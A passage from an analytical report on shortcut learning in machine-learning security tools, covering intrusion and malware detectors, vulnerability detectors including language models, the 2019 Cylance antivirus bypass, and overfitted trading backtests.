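The same dataset has other flaws. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) examined its use for identifying which application produced the traffic. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of source port, destination port and protocol appeared in no other application's traffic. A simple model that used only the two ports and the TCP sequence number was 93.3% accurate, nearly as accurate as a neural network that received the first 600 bytes of each packet with the IP addresses masked (93.6%). The sequence number, which keeps a connection's packets in order, starts at an arbitrary value and counts up, so it can help identify a particular connection but contains no information about what an application does.

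### Attacks that worked only one way

Several published models classified CIC-IDS-2017 traffic with average precision and recall above 99%. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced these results with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and examined how it detected Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in encryption software. The attacker sends a short message but gives its length as much greater. A vulnerable server sends back that many bytes, taking the extra ones from its memory.

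Trustee's full tree for this model had 899 nodes, but a single test of whether the server's largest packet exceeded about 12,000 bytes separated all the Heartbleed samples from everything else. A packet that large is a reasonable sign of Heartbleed. When the researchers removed this measurement, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the attacking tool had never closed its connections between messages.

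They then used the same tool to make 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks, closing the connection after the server's first reply. The random forest missed every one. According to the tree, the forest should have caught them, since the replies were about as large as before. The forest must have depended on other features that changed when the connection closed early, such as its timing. This is a shortcut, because an attacker can steal data without keeping the connection open. The result is less surprising given how few Heartbleed samples the dataset contained, with only three in the quarter reserved for testing.

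The same tree identified two password-guessing attacks by their destination ports, 21 and 22, the standard ports for the services under attack. The researchers did not test this suspected shortcut separately.

Another model, nPrintML, used 4,480 packet-header bits per flow and had an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017. The decision tree that Trustee extracted from it split first on bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field. Jacobs and colleagues removed those bits and retrained the model, then did the same with the next most useful fields until only the TCP options bits were left. The F1 was still 0.990, because the attacks and the normal traffic differed in so many incidental ways that the model could tell them apart without the most obvious cues.

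The researchers also tested nPrintML on traffic from their own university campus, labeled by Suricata, an intrusion detection system. The average F1 was 0.282. nPrintML did not identify any of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts as such, and it found only 14% of the port scans, in which an attacker checks which services a machine is running. It also classified 19% of the flows that had triggered no alert as attacks. On a busy network, this would produce more false alarms than staff could handle. The test doesn't show whether the TTL caused the failure, but there is a more specific explanation for the missed port scans. Most scans in the training data consisted of a single packet, and the tree suggested that the model was identifying scans by the absence of a second packet. Most scans on the campus network had a second packet.

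### Detecting a flood by counting packets

Kitsune is an intrusion detector that trains only on normal traffic. It uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. It treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. Its developers tested it on traffic recorded while Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, spread through a network of nine such devices and three PCs.

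Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, noticed that the number of packets per second jumped when the attack began. They compared Kitsune, which calculates 115 features for each packet, with a method that only counted packets in a sliding 10-second window. It raised an alarm when the count fell outside these limits:

lower limit = Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

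upper limit = Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

A quarter of the normal counts fall below Q1, and three quarters fall below Q3. If Q1 were 100 packets and Q3 were 140, the limits would be 40 and 200.

The packet count had an AUC of 0.998, and Kitsune had 0.968. At a false-positive rate of 0.001, the packet count caught 99.6% of the attack packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. Arp and colleagues caution that this does not show that counting packets would detect Mirai on a real network, where the attack would probably make up a tiny part of the traffic. It also does not show that Kitsune can't detect other attacks. They conclude that the test was too easy to justify such a complex detector. All normal activity also seemed to stop when the attack started, which suggests that someone may have joined separate recordings.

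The comparison shows that packet volume was enough to do well on this test, but not that Kitsune used it. To test whether it did, Jacobs and colleagues edited the recording. They spaced out the requests that infected devices had sent to find other devices, keeping the traffic within limits such as 10 to 50 packets per second. As the volume of the attack fell, Kitsune's error scores fell into the range for normal traffic. Some harmless packets also got unusually high scores, which the researchers could not fully explain.

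Kitsune depended on traffic volume, but it is hard to call this a shortcut. A sudden flood of packets is a real sign of some attacks, and a detector trained only on normal traffic can't learn a false link between volume and an attack label. The main fault was in the test recording, which contained an attack with unusually high traffic volume.

### What happens after retraining

Many of these experiments alter a field only in the test data, so the drop in accuracy may partly reflect unfamiliar input. To separate that effect from the loss of information, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, made the same change in the training and test data and retrained the model. Cherepanov and colleagues ran a similar comparison. The first row of the table gives accuracy and the others give macro-F1, the average F1 over all classes.

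| Model | Fields masked or set to zero | Original | Changed in testing only | Changed in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherepanov and colleagues' network | Ports, sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 93.6% | 50.2% | 91.1% |
| YaTC | IP addresses | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| NetMamba | IP addresses | 99.4% | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| ET-BERT | IP addresses | 82.4% | 4.3% | 35.3% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the drops for YaTC and NetMamba came mostly from unfamiliar input. That may be right, but recovery after retraining doesn't show that the original model ignored the addresses. A retrained model can switch to another cue, as nPrintML did each time it lost one. Changing only the test data measures how sensitive a trained model is to the change, while retraining measures how well a model can do with the remaining fields. If those fields also contain shortcuts, a model can recover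 fully by relying on them. After retraining, ET-BERT still scored 47 points lower than it had originally, either because the addresses held information it couldn't replace or because the change interfered with its earlier training on other traffic.

### The same machines in training and testing

An internal test is especially likely to overstate accuracy if traffic from the same machine appears in both the training and the test data. When Yu and colleagues raised the share of source addresses that appeared in both sets from 0% to 100%, the accuracy of ET-BERT rose by 32 points and that of a simpler model by 33. After they masked addresses, ports and other identifiers, the same increase in overlap raised accuracy by only about 8 points. Most of the accuracy gained from the overlap therefore depended on identifiers.

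They also compared a random split of flows with one in which no machine started connections in both the training and test data. On the ISCX VPN dataset, the second split lowered NetMamba's macro-F1 from 72.6% to 23.6% and YaTC's from 78.3% to 23.2%. On USTC-TFC, a dataset of malware and ordinary traffic, both models' scores fell from about 99% to 75%. Not all of this loss is due to shortcuts, since different machines may use the same applications differently.

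In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) present BiasSeeker, a way to look for suspicious fields before anyone trains a model. It calculates how much each packet field reveals about the label, using a measure called adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

I is the information that the field and the label share, E is the amount they would share by chance, and H is the larger of their two entropies. A score near 0 means they share about as much information as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means each determines the other. An expert then reviews the highest-scoring fields and decides which have no sensible connection to the task. BiasSeeker scores fields one at a time, so it could miss two fields that predict the label only in combination.

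Wang and colleagues used 19 public datasets and, for six of them, measured the effect of removing suspect fields. The table shows NetMamba's accuracy. The server name is the website or service that a device requests when it opens an encrypted connection.

| Dataset | All fields | Addresses and ports set to zero | Server name set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (applications) | 94.7% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
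| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (applications) | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN) | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| SurfsharkVPN (VPN) | 96.2% | 94.1% | 97.8% |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malware) | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Ransomware (malware) | 39.1% | 28.7% | 37.9% |

Removing addresses and ports lowered accuracy on all six datasets. Wang and colleagues say that removing server names did too, but their results show small gains on three of the six.

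Although most of the losses are small, results from Yu and colleagues make it doubtful that NetMamba hardly needs these fields. On the ISCX VPN data, NetMamba lost 5 points when Wang and colleagues blanked the addresses and ports, and 49 points when Yu and colleagues tested it on traffic from different machines. The two studies prepared their data differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a machine can leave traces in many fields, so blanking a few of them is a much weaker test than using traffic from a machine absent from the training data.

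### Dates and addresses in 3.6 million flows

Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model to separate attacks from normal traffic in CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset of 3,617,388 flows. They put each of the 126 recording sessions entirely in either the training data or the test data. In the table, "behavior" means measurements within a flow, such as packet sizes, volumes and timing.

| Macro-F1 | All 75 fields | Without host addresses | Behavior only | Behavior and timestamps |
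|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 88.4% | 88.1% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Random forest | 89.1% | 89.1% | 92.6% | 97.4% |
| Neural network | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.6% | 84.1% |
| Linear model | 89.9% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Removing the addresses made almost no difference, even though one machine had launched nearly all the attacks in six categories. Scores improved only when the researchers also removed ports and protocol details. They take this as evidence that these fields had made the models specific to the laboratory network. The improvement is uncertain because scores varied across the three random splits, with standard deviations mostly of 6 to 8 points.

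The timestamps are a much clearer shortcut. With them, LightGBM could pick out the dates of each attack, then use behavior to separate attacks from normal traffic within those dates. Its detection rate for ARP spoofing, in which an attacker tricks devices into sending their traffic through its own machine, rose from 35.7% to 99.5%. The linear model gained nothing, because its score can only rise or fall steadily with the date, so it can't single out separate periods. Testing on separate recording sessions did not expose the problem, because different recordings of the same attack came from the same period. On a live network, every new flow has a later date than the training data.

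Splitting the flows at random instead, so that one session could appear in both the training and test sets, raised LightGBM's attack detection rate with all 75 fields from 80.6% to 93.5%. But its macro-F1 fell slightly, from 88.4% to 88.0%.

The models did worst on DNS beaconing, in which an infected device hides messages to its controller among routine lookups of internet addresses. With all 75 fields, three of the four models caught 27.8% of these flows. With only the behavioral fields, none caught any. Roy and Minu say the models had memorized the attacker's address, but the comparison also removed ports and protocol details, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the address. The beacons also made up only 1,611 of more than a million flows, and each one looked much like an ordinary lookup. Detecting them would probably require a model that analyzes many flows together.

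Using only traffic behavior, the three nonlinear models caught more than 99.8% of denial-of-service attacks, network scans and attacks on databases. Roy and Minu describe these behavioral patterns as genuine signatures of the attacks. That is plausible for a denial-of-service flood, but their data came from one laboratory, and the laboratory setup can shape behavior too. The Heartbleed detector also used packet sizes and timing, and it failed when the attacker closed the connection.

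### From benchmarks to commercial products

The models in these studies are research systems with public code or data, and their failures don't show that any particular commercial product has the same fault. Jacobs and colleagues say their cases are "in no way representative" even of published research, because they could examine only models whose results they could fully reproduce. A vendor may have real traffic from many customers, which would avoid the problem of attacks that all come from one machine.

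A score of 99% on CIC-IDS-2017 or the ISCX VPN data is weak evidence that a product will work on a customer's network, because a model can get that score from the TTL or a missing header. Such evidence is common in research. Arp and colleagues found that more than half of 30 leading security papers relied at least partly on laboratory tests alone. A customer could learn more by running the product on its own traffic and staging familiar attacks from a different machine, with a different operating system and timing.

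Wang and colleagues point out that addresses and similar fields can still be useful on a network that rarely changes, such as one in a factory. That argument works better for recognizing a known machine than an attacker, who can choose which computer to use and how fast to send packets. The port scanners on the campus network sent the second packet, which nPrintML did not account for, to keep the target from activating a defense against floods.

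## What do malware and vulnerability detectors rely on?

Security researchers also use machine learning to inspect programs rather than the traffic they send. Malware detectors classify files as harmful or harmless, and vulnerability detectors search source code for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Both can score well by using cues such as the app store a program came from or the number of loops in a piece of code.

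Arp and colleagues found that counting packets beat the Kitsune intrusion detector on its own test. To see how common such problems are in published research, they also reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences over ten years. They looked for ten pitfalls, such as unrepresentative data and tuning a model on the test set. Every paper had at least three, and six papers (20%) had spurious correlations.

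The 20% figure is probably too low for these 30 papers. Researchers can describe their data and trained model in full without knowing that they contain a spurious correlation. If a paper reports only scores and doesn't try to explain the model's decisions, readers can't judge whether the model relied on a false cue. The reviewers marked such cases "unclear from text" and gave the papers the benefit of the doubt. They had also chosen the papers as prominent examples, so 20% isn't an estimate for the whole field.

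Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the reviewed papers' authors. All 49 who replied agreed that their paper might have at least one of the ten pitfalls, yet the papers had discussed only 22% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) similarly reviewed 72 security papers that used or tested large language models. Each paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them.

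### Android apps and their stores

Researchers who study Android malware often take their apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, the official store. But about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus programs flag as malicious come from Chinese stores. Harmless apps drawn at random from AndroZoo will therefore come mostly from Google Play, and malicious ones mostly from Chinese stores.

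Arp and colleagues tested what this does to two published sets of features for detecting malware, DREBIN and OPSEQS. Their first dataset combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, Anzhi and AppChina. Their second used the same harmless apps and malware from Google Play. In the table, precision is the share of flagged apps that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector flagged.

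| Features | Source of malware | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Chinese stores | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| DREBIN | Google Play | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.846 |
| OPSEQS | Chinese stores | 0.972 | 0.822 | 0.883 |
| OPSEQS | Google Play | 0.948 | 0.713 | 0.734 |

With DREBIN, the number of malicious apps the detector missed rose from 36 to 154 per 1,000. Its accuracy barely changed because the data had ten harmless apps for every malicious one. Labeling every app harmless would give 91% accuracy.

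One of the five features that counted most toward a "harmless" verdict was the web address play.google.com, which suggests that the model was partly identifying the store. DREBIN had easily detected malware from the Chinese stores Anzhi and AppChina when the harmless apps came from elsewhere, but when the researchers took both harmless and malicious apps from the same store, its recall was only 0.801 for Anzhi and 0.762 for AppChina. Malware on Google Play may also be harder to detect, perhaps because it had to get past Google's own checks, but this experiment makes that less likely to explain all of the earlier drop.

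This is a demonstrated shortcut, because controlling for the store changed the result. The shortcut would not help a company screening apps for one store, since all those apps have the same origin.

### Programmers and their templates

Arp and colleagues also experimented with models that use coding style to identify who wrote a piece of code. Researchers often test these models on entries to Google Code Jam, a competition in which everyone solves the same problems, so that the models can't identify people by what their code does. The dataset contained 1,632 files from 204 programmers, who each solved the same eight problems.

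Competitors have limited time, and most paste their own template into every entry, including code that the problem doesn't need. This unused code identifies the programmer almost like a signature. When Arp and colleagues removed it from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level.

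The models had clearly relied on the templates, though some of the 48% may have arisen because they had not been trained on cleaned-up files, as in the traffic experiments that changed only the test data. Encouragingly, the loss after retraining was small, so the files contained enough other evidence of style to identify most of the programmers. The models had made much less use of that evidence while the templates were available.

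### Unused space in Windows programs

Some malware detectors read a program's raw bytes, so nobody has to choose features in advance. A Windows program file contains compiled code, but also parts that don't affect what the program does. One is a header kept for compatibility with DOS, an operating system from the 1980s. Another is slack space, the unused gaps left because each section of the file has to start at a multiple of a fixed size.

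In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) measured how much these parts influenced two neural networks, MalConv and BBDNN. They used integrated gradients, a method that changes an empty file into the real one in small steps and adds up each byte's effect on the output. The table shows each part's average share of this influence.

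| Model | Files | Code | Slack space | DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Harmless | 54% | 26% | 5% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% |
| BBDNN | Harmless | 48% | 41% | 2% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% |

The code had the most influence in every case, but slack space had nearly as much in BBDNN's analysis of harmless files, even though it contains nothing that runs. The difference between harmless and malicious files may come from how the files were chosen, since all 210 harmless ones came from the system folder of a fresh copy of Windows 11. Programs from one company were probably built with similar tools, which could leave similar gaps.

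These figures point only to suspected shortcuts, as a heat map of an X-ray does. Perasso and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and they didn't test whether changing the slack space would change the verdicts.

### Searching source code for flaws

VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for flaws in how programs use buffers, the blocks of memory they set aside for data. If a program writes more data than a buffer can hold, the excess can overwrite other memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Arp and colleagues examined the network's dataset of 39,757 code snippets, 26% of which contained a flaw.

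Some buffer sizes appeared almost only in safe snippets. Of 116 buffers with a size of 32, 115 were in safe code, as were 96 of the 100 with a size of 1,024. These sizes were too rare to explain the network's overall score, and the network didn't receive them directly because VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders such as "INT1" before analyzing the code. When the researchers traced its decisions, they found that it relied heavily on these placeholders, which often stood for buffer sizes, and on punctuation. "INT1" was among the ten most important pieces of a snippet in 71% of cases, and an opening parenthesis in 61%.

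A much simpler model, which only recorded which runs of three adjacent symbols appeared in a snippet, did better. When both models were set to raise false alarms on 2.9% of safe snippets, it caught 96.3% of the flaws and VulDeePecker caught 81.8%. The researchers concluded that VulDeePecker was combining telltale symbols instead of following what the code does. This is reasonable, but they didn't alter the symbols and rerun the network, so this too is a suspected shortcut. VulDeePecker also cuts each snippet to 50 symbols, which sometimes removes the information anyone would need to tell whether the data fits in the buffer.

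### What word counts can predict

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found that 88% of 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning asked the model to decide whether a single function, a block of code, contains a vulnerability. The model often lacks the information it needs, because the answer depends on the rest of the program. For example, a function that divides by a number it receives will crash if that number is zero, but this is a vulnerability only if another part of the program can send it a zero.

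Researchers spent more than 150 hours checking by hand 300 functions labeled as vulnerable in three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Only 151 were the source of a real vulnerability, and the researchers needed information from outside the function to identify every one of them. For 82 of 90 functions labeled as safe, they could imagine a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

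To see how models could score well anyway, they trained a simple classifier using only word counts from each function. The table compares its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with the best published results. The third column shows the F1 of a program that flags every function as vulnerable, assuming the test data has the same share of vulnerable functions as the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Labeled vulnerable | F1 if every function is flagged | F1 from word counts | Best published F1 |
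|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The BigVul result is striking, but the F1 of 0.62 on Devign means little, because flagging every function as vulnerable would score slightly higher. Accuracy is more informative there. Word counts reached 63%, compared with 52% for calling every function safe and 68% for the best detector. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless, so the best detector relied on more than word counts.

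Risse and colleagues write that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for the high scores, but they acknowledge that they didn't prove the leading detectors use them. The scores could have other explanations. Earlier work they cite found many duplicates in these datasets, and a model can recognize a copy of a function from its training data by the words alone. A model may also be able to estimate risk without enough information to determine whether a function is vulnerable, since some kinds of function are more dangerous than others.

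The labels are also unreliable. The datasets label a function as vulnerable if a security patch changed it. This is an imperfect proxy, like medical spending for medical need, because patches also tidy up neighboring code or adjust functions that call the faulty one. In the BigVul sample, only 39 of 100 functions labeled as vulnerable actually were. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, a perfect detector that flagged only the real vulnerabilities would match 39% of the positive labels and have an F1 of about 0.56. A detector that scores 0.96 must be predicting something else, perhaps which functions programmers tend to change in a security patch.

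### Language models and the patched version

PrimeVul, a newer dataset of about 224,500 functions, removes duplicates, corrects many labels and tests models on later code than they trained on. Scores on it are far lower. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) compared several language models with a classifier that received only 23 simple measurements of each function, such as its number of loops, local variables and memory allocations. The best language model, UniXcoder, had an F1 of 0.207, and the classifier had 0.203. A classifier given one of the measurements reached more than 90% of the language models' performance. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 0.053, barely above the 0.044 for random guessing.

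When Weissberg and colleagues changed one of the measurements, the language models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount. This suggests that the models were using the same information, which the similar scores alone would not show. It is also much better evidence than the word counts, because it shows what the models respond to.

It is less clear that vulnerability detectors should ignore cues such as a function's length and complexity. Programmers have more opportunities to make mistakes in long, complicated functions, so complexity is a real sign of risk and could help a security team decide what to review first. But the team can't use it to determine whether a flaw is still there, because a patch may add only a single check and leave the function as long and complicated as before.

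PrimeVul tests this with pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its patched version. Since the two are nearly identical, a model that relies on general features of the code will tend to give both the same answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that language models, including large general-purpose ones, rarely judge both versions correctly. *VulInstruct* (2025) cites an evaluation in which leading models were less than 12% accurate at distinguishing vulnerable code from patched code. If that figure is the share of pairs with both answers right, it is below the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each function. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

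Other experiments changed features of the code that don't affect security. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that earlier work by Risse and others showed detectors depended on variable names and on statements that never run. Rewriting these doesn't change how the program behaves, so a detector that changes its verdict is relying on a shortcut. Those tests used an older type of language model, however. Training on rewritten code helped only partly because, as Risse and colleagues explain, the models adapted to the particular kinds of rewriting they had seen.

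A model can also detect flaws indirectly. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, studied how one language model works internally and found that it mainly recognized safe coding patterns rather than flaws. Disabling one layer cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 6%. This shows that the layer was essential, but not that the model was using a false cue. Human reviewers also look for missing safety checks. The approach would become a shortcut if the model called code safe just because it contained a check that looked right but protected the wrong variable.

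Vulnerability detectors can also make errors in following the code without relying on a shortcut. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examined tools that analyze whole software projects, which provides context that a single function lacks. Most of the tools based on language models still raised false alarms about data that the program had already checked or cleaned. They also got the order in which complicated code would run wrong.

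### When a system has to trigger the flaw

Developers can require a model to prove that a flaw exists instead of just giving a verdict. The model has to produce an input that makes the program crash or do something it shouldn't, and a separate tool runs the input and checks the result. Risse and colleagues recommend a similar approach, a test case that exploits the vulnerability in its real context, as a much stronger alternative to classifying functions.

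Requiring a system to make the program crash removes much of the criticism. A classifier can correctly flag a vulnerable function because it is long or has suspicious variable names, but neither clue would help a system cause a crash. The result also doesn't depend on whether someone labeled the function correctly.

The proof has to work on the actual software, though, using an input that an attacker could supply. Suppose the system takes the function that divides by a number, writes a small program that sends it a zero, and reports the crash. The crash is real, but the original software may check for zero before it ever calls the function. The researchers' 82 imagined programs show that almost any function can look vulnerable in the wrong program. The check also has to match the kind of flaw, since a program that reveals a password to the wrong person may never crash.

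Shortcuts can still affect what the system misses. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable. To save time, the system tests only the 1,000 that a model ranks as most suspicious, and the model ranks them mainly by length. If those 1,000 include 12 of the vulnerable functions and the system triggers the flaws in 10, every flaw it reports is genuine, because a successful attack proves that a flaw is present. But it has missed the other 10 vulnerable functions, including eight shorter ones that it never tested. No number of failed attacks can prove that a program has no flaws, so a customer would be wrong to read "10 found, 10 confirmed" as a sign that the rest of the code is safe.

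Tests on known vulnerabilities have another weakness. If a flaw was public before the model's training cutoff, its training data may describe the flaw and perhaps also how to trigger it. Evertz and colleagues warn about such leakage, which is hard to rule out when companies don't disclose their training data. In their experiment with a vulnerability detector, adding 20% of the test data to the training data raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. Triggering an old flaw shows that the flaw is real, but triggering a new one is better evidence that the system can find flaws by itself.

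### The Cylance antivirus

The best-documented case in a commercial product involves CylancePROTECT, an antivirus program that relied on machine learning more heavily than most competitors. BlackBerry had bought the program's maker, Cylance, for $1.4 billion earlier in 2019. Cylance's founder, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the program considered 4 million features of a file and had trained on about a billion files (*Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'*, 2019).

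In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could make the product accept known malware as harmless. The product gave great weight to certain features associated with a legitimate program, and simple changes to a malicious file could exploit this without affecting what the malware did. The score of WannaCry, which had crippled hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545 on a scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless).

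The CERT Coordination Center investigated a bypass of Cylance's antivirus products in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The bypass reportedly worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, while Cylance's own tests found a rate of 50%. The center judged that an attacker would need little effort or skill at either rate.

### A learned cue or a design choice

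Cylance had a mechanism for marking certain legitimate programs as safe, known as whitelisting. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* suggests that it was meant to avoid false alarms. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, told Vice that the real problem was how much weight the whitelisted programs had in the scoring. On this account, Cylance's engineers had unwittingly created the fault through a deliberate design choice, and the model had not learned it from a pattern in its data.

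Permeh's explanation sounds more like shortcut learning. He told Vice that the model learns the attributes of good files, and that it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that." *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) also describes the trust as learned during training. CERT/CC combines the two explanations, mentioning Cylance's unusual design choices for whitelisting but calling the excessive reliance on specific details a common weakness of machine learning.

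An ordinary whitelist recognizes a particular file and doesn't affect the score of any other. Cylance's product also extended trust to unrelated files that shared some of the trusted program's features. Changing those features changed the verdict, which shows that the product relied on a false cue but not where the features' influence came from. To find out, someone would have to retrain the model without the whitelisting mechanism and check whether the same features still had so much influence.

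### The repair

Cylance released a fix on July 21, three days after Skylight's announcement. BlackBerry (2019) said it had added checks for signs of tampering, enabled the model to detect when some features had a disproportionate effect, and removed the features most open to manipulation. It also disputed Skylight's claim of a universal bypass, saying that the technique worked against one component of the product in certain circumstances. But according to Vice, Skylight had also run malicious files on a computer protected by the full product, which hadn't stopped them.

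CERT/CC expected the fix to block the specific technique and make similar ones harder to find. It doubted that the fix solved the underlying problem, because the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to manipulate the score. CERT/CC inferred this from other kinds of neural network, such as those for recognizing faces, and knew of no public evidence on whether it also held for program files. Ashkenazy was similarly skeptical. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, he said that removing the bias would require changing the model's features, retraining it and testing it thoroughly.

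BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to try the technique and some others on the updated product. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product's machine-learning features detected every altered file. This is good evidence that the fix worked against the methods SE Labs tried, though BlackBerry commissioned the test and its summary omits the number of files tested. The test doesn't rule out other methods that could evade detection.

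Neither CERT/CC nor the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded a real attack that used the weakness, or any financial loss. In its alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), the agency says only that an attacker "could" get past the product. The lack of recorded attacks is only modestly reassuring, because malware that an antivirus program classifies as harmless doesn't set off an alarm.

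## How do false patterns enter trading and market-forecasting models?

Chance patterns are a particular problem in finance because the stock market has only one price history. Researchers test many trading rules on it, and collecting the new data that would expose rules that worked only by chance takes years. Other false patterns are harder to expose. A badly chosen control variable can create a convincing but false link between a company's characteristics and its returns, and no amount of data will remove it. A language model asked to "predict" an old event may have been trained on news reports of the outcome.

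### The best of many worthless strategies

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. Investors often judge the result by its Sharpe ratio, which compares the strategy's excess return (its return above that of a safe asset, such as a government note) with how much that return varies:

annual Sharpe ratio = (average excess return / standard deviation of excess returns) × √(periods per year)

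A strategy with an average excess return of 0.5% a month and a standard deviation of 3% has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.58.

A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over y years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, or 0.45 for five years. A single worthless strategy therefore has only about a 1% chance of showing a ratio above 1 over that period.

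Researchers rarely test a single strategy, however. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the best ratio to expect from N independent strategies that are all worthless:

expected best ratio ≈ [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))] / √y

Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, γ is a constant of about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 45 strategies, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 2.01 and 2.40, so the numerator is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or about 2.24. Dividing by √5 gives an expected best ratio of 1.00 over five years. The best of 45 strategies will exceed 1 about 44% of the time, compared with 1% for a single strategy, so Bailey and colleagues overstate the odds when they say that anyone who tries more than 45 strategies on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to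 find a ratio of 1.

The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best ratio, 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Even a simple trading model can produce many strategies, since seven on/off settings give 128 combinations. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices, then looked for the best day of the month to buy, number of days to hold and point at which to cut losses. The best of the 8,800 possible combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard significance test that ignored the other combinations put the chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero at under 1%.

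For 8,800 independent strategies, the formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9. The actual result was lower, at 1.27, probably because many of the combinations were nearly the same, such as buying on the 11th day and buying on the 12th. About 100 independent strategies would produce a ratio of 1.27, although one random series is only a rough guide.

Holding back some of the data doesn't keep out false patterns if the researcher can look at that data, change the strategy and try again. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who announced a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six months later, which meant testing it on prices that did not yet exist when they announced it.

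A worthless strategy should earn nothing on average, before trading costs. Bailey and colleagues argue that choosing the strategy with the best backtest can lead to losses. In one simulation, they forced every random series to have the same overall average, so a strategy that did well in the first half had to do badly in the second. In another, profits tended to drift back to a long-run level, and the result was similar. These losses follow from the simulations' assumptions and would occur in a real market only if gains tend to reverse. If good months tend to follow good months, choosing the past winner would help.

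### Correcting for the number of attempts

In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014) proposed a correction for this kind of selection. It builds on their earlier probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which measures how confident an investor can be that a strategy's true ratio exceeds some benchmark. López de Prado's slides for QWAFAFEW (2017), a finance discussion group, give the formula:

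confidence = Z[(SR − SR*) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²)]

Z is the standard normal distribution, SR is the measured ratio per period, SR* is the benchmark and n is the number of returns. Skew measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurt measures how often extreme returns occur. A strategy that makes small steady gains and occasionally loses heavily has negative skew, which lowers the confidence.

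The deflated Sharpe ratio raises the benchmark a strategy must beat to account for the number of strategies tested, according to CAIA, an association for investment professionals. The benchmark becomes the highest Sharpe ratio expected from the same number of worthless strategies, given how widely the ratios of the tested strategies vary.

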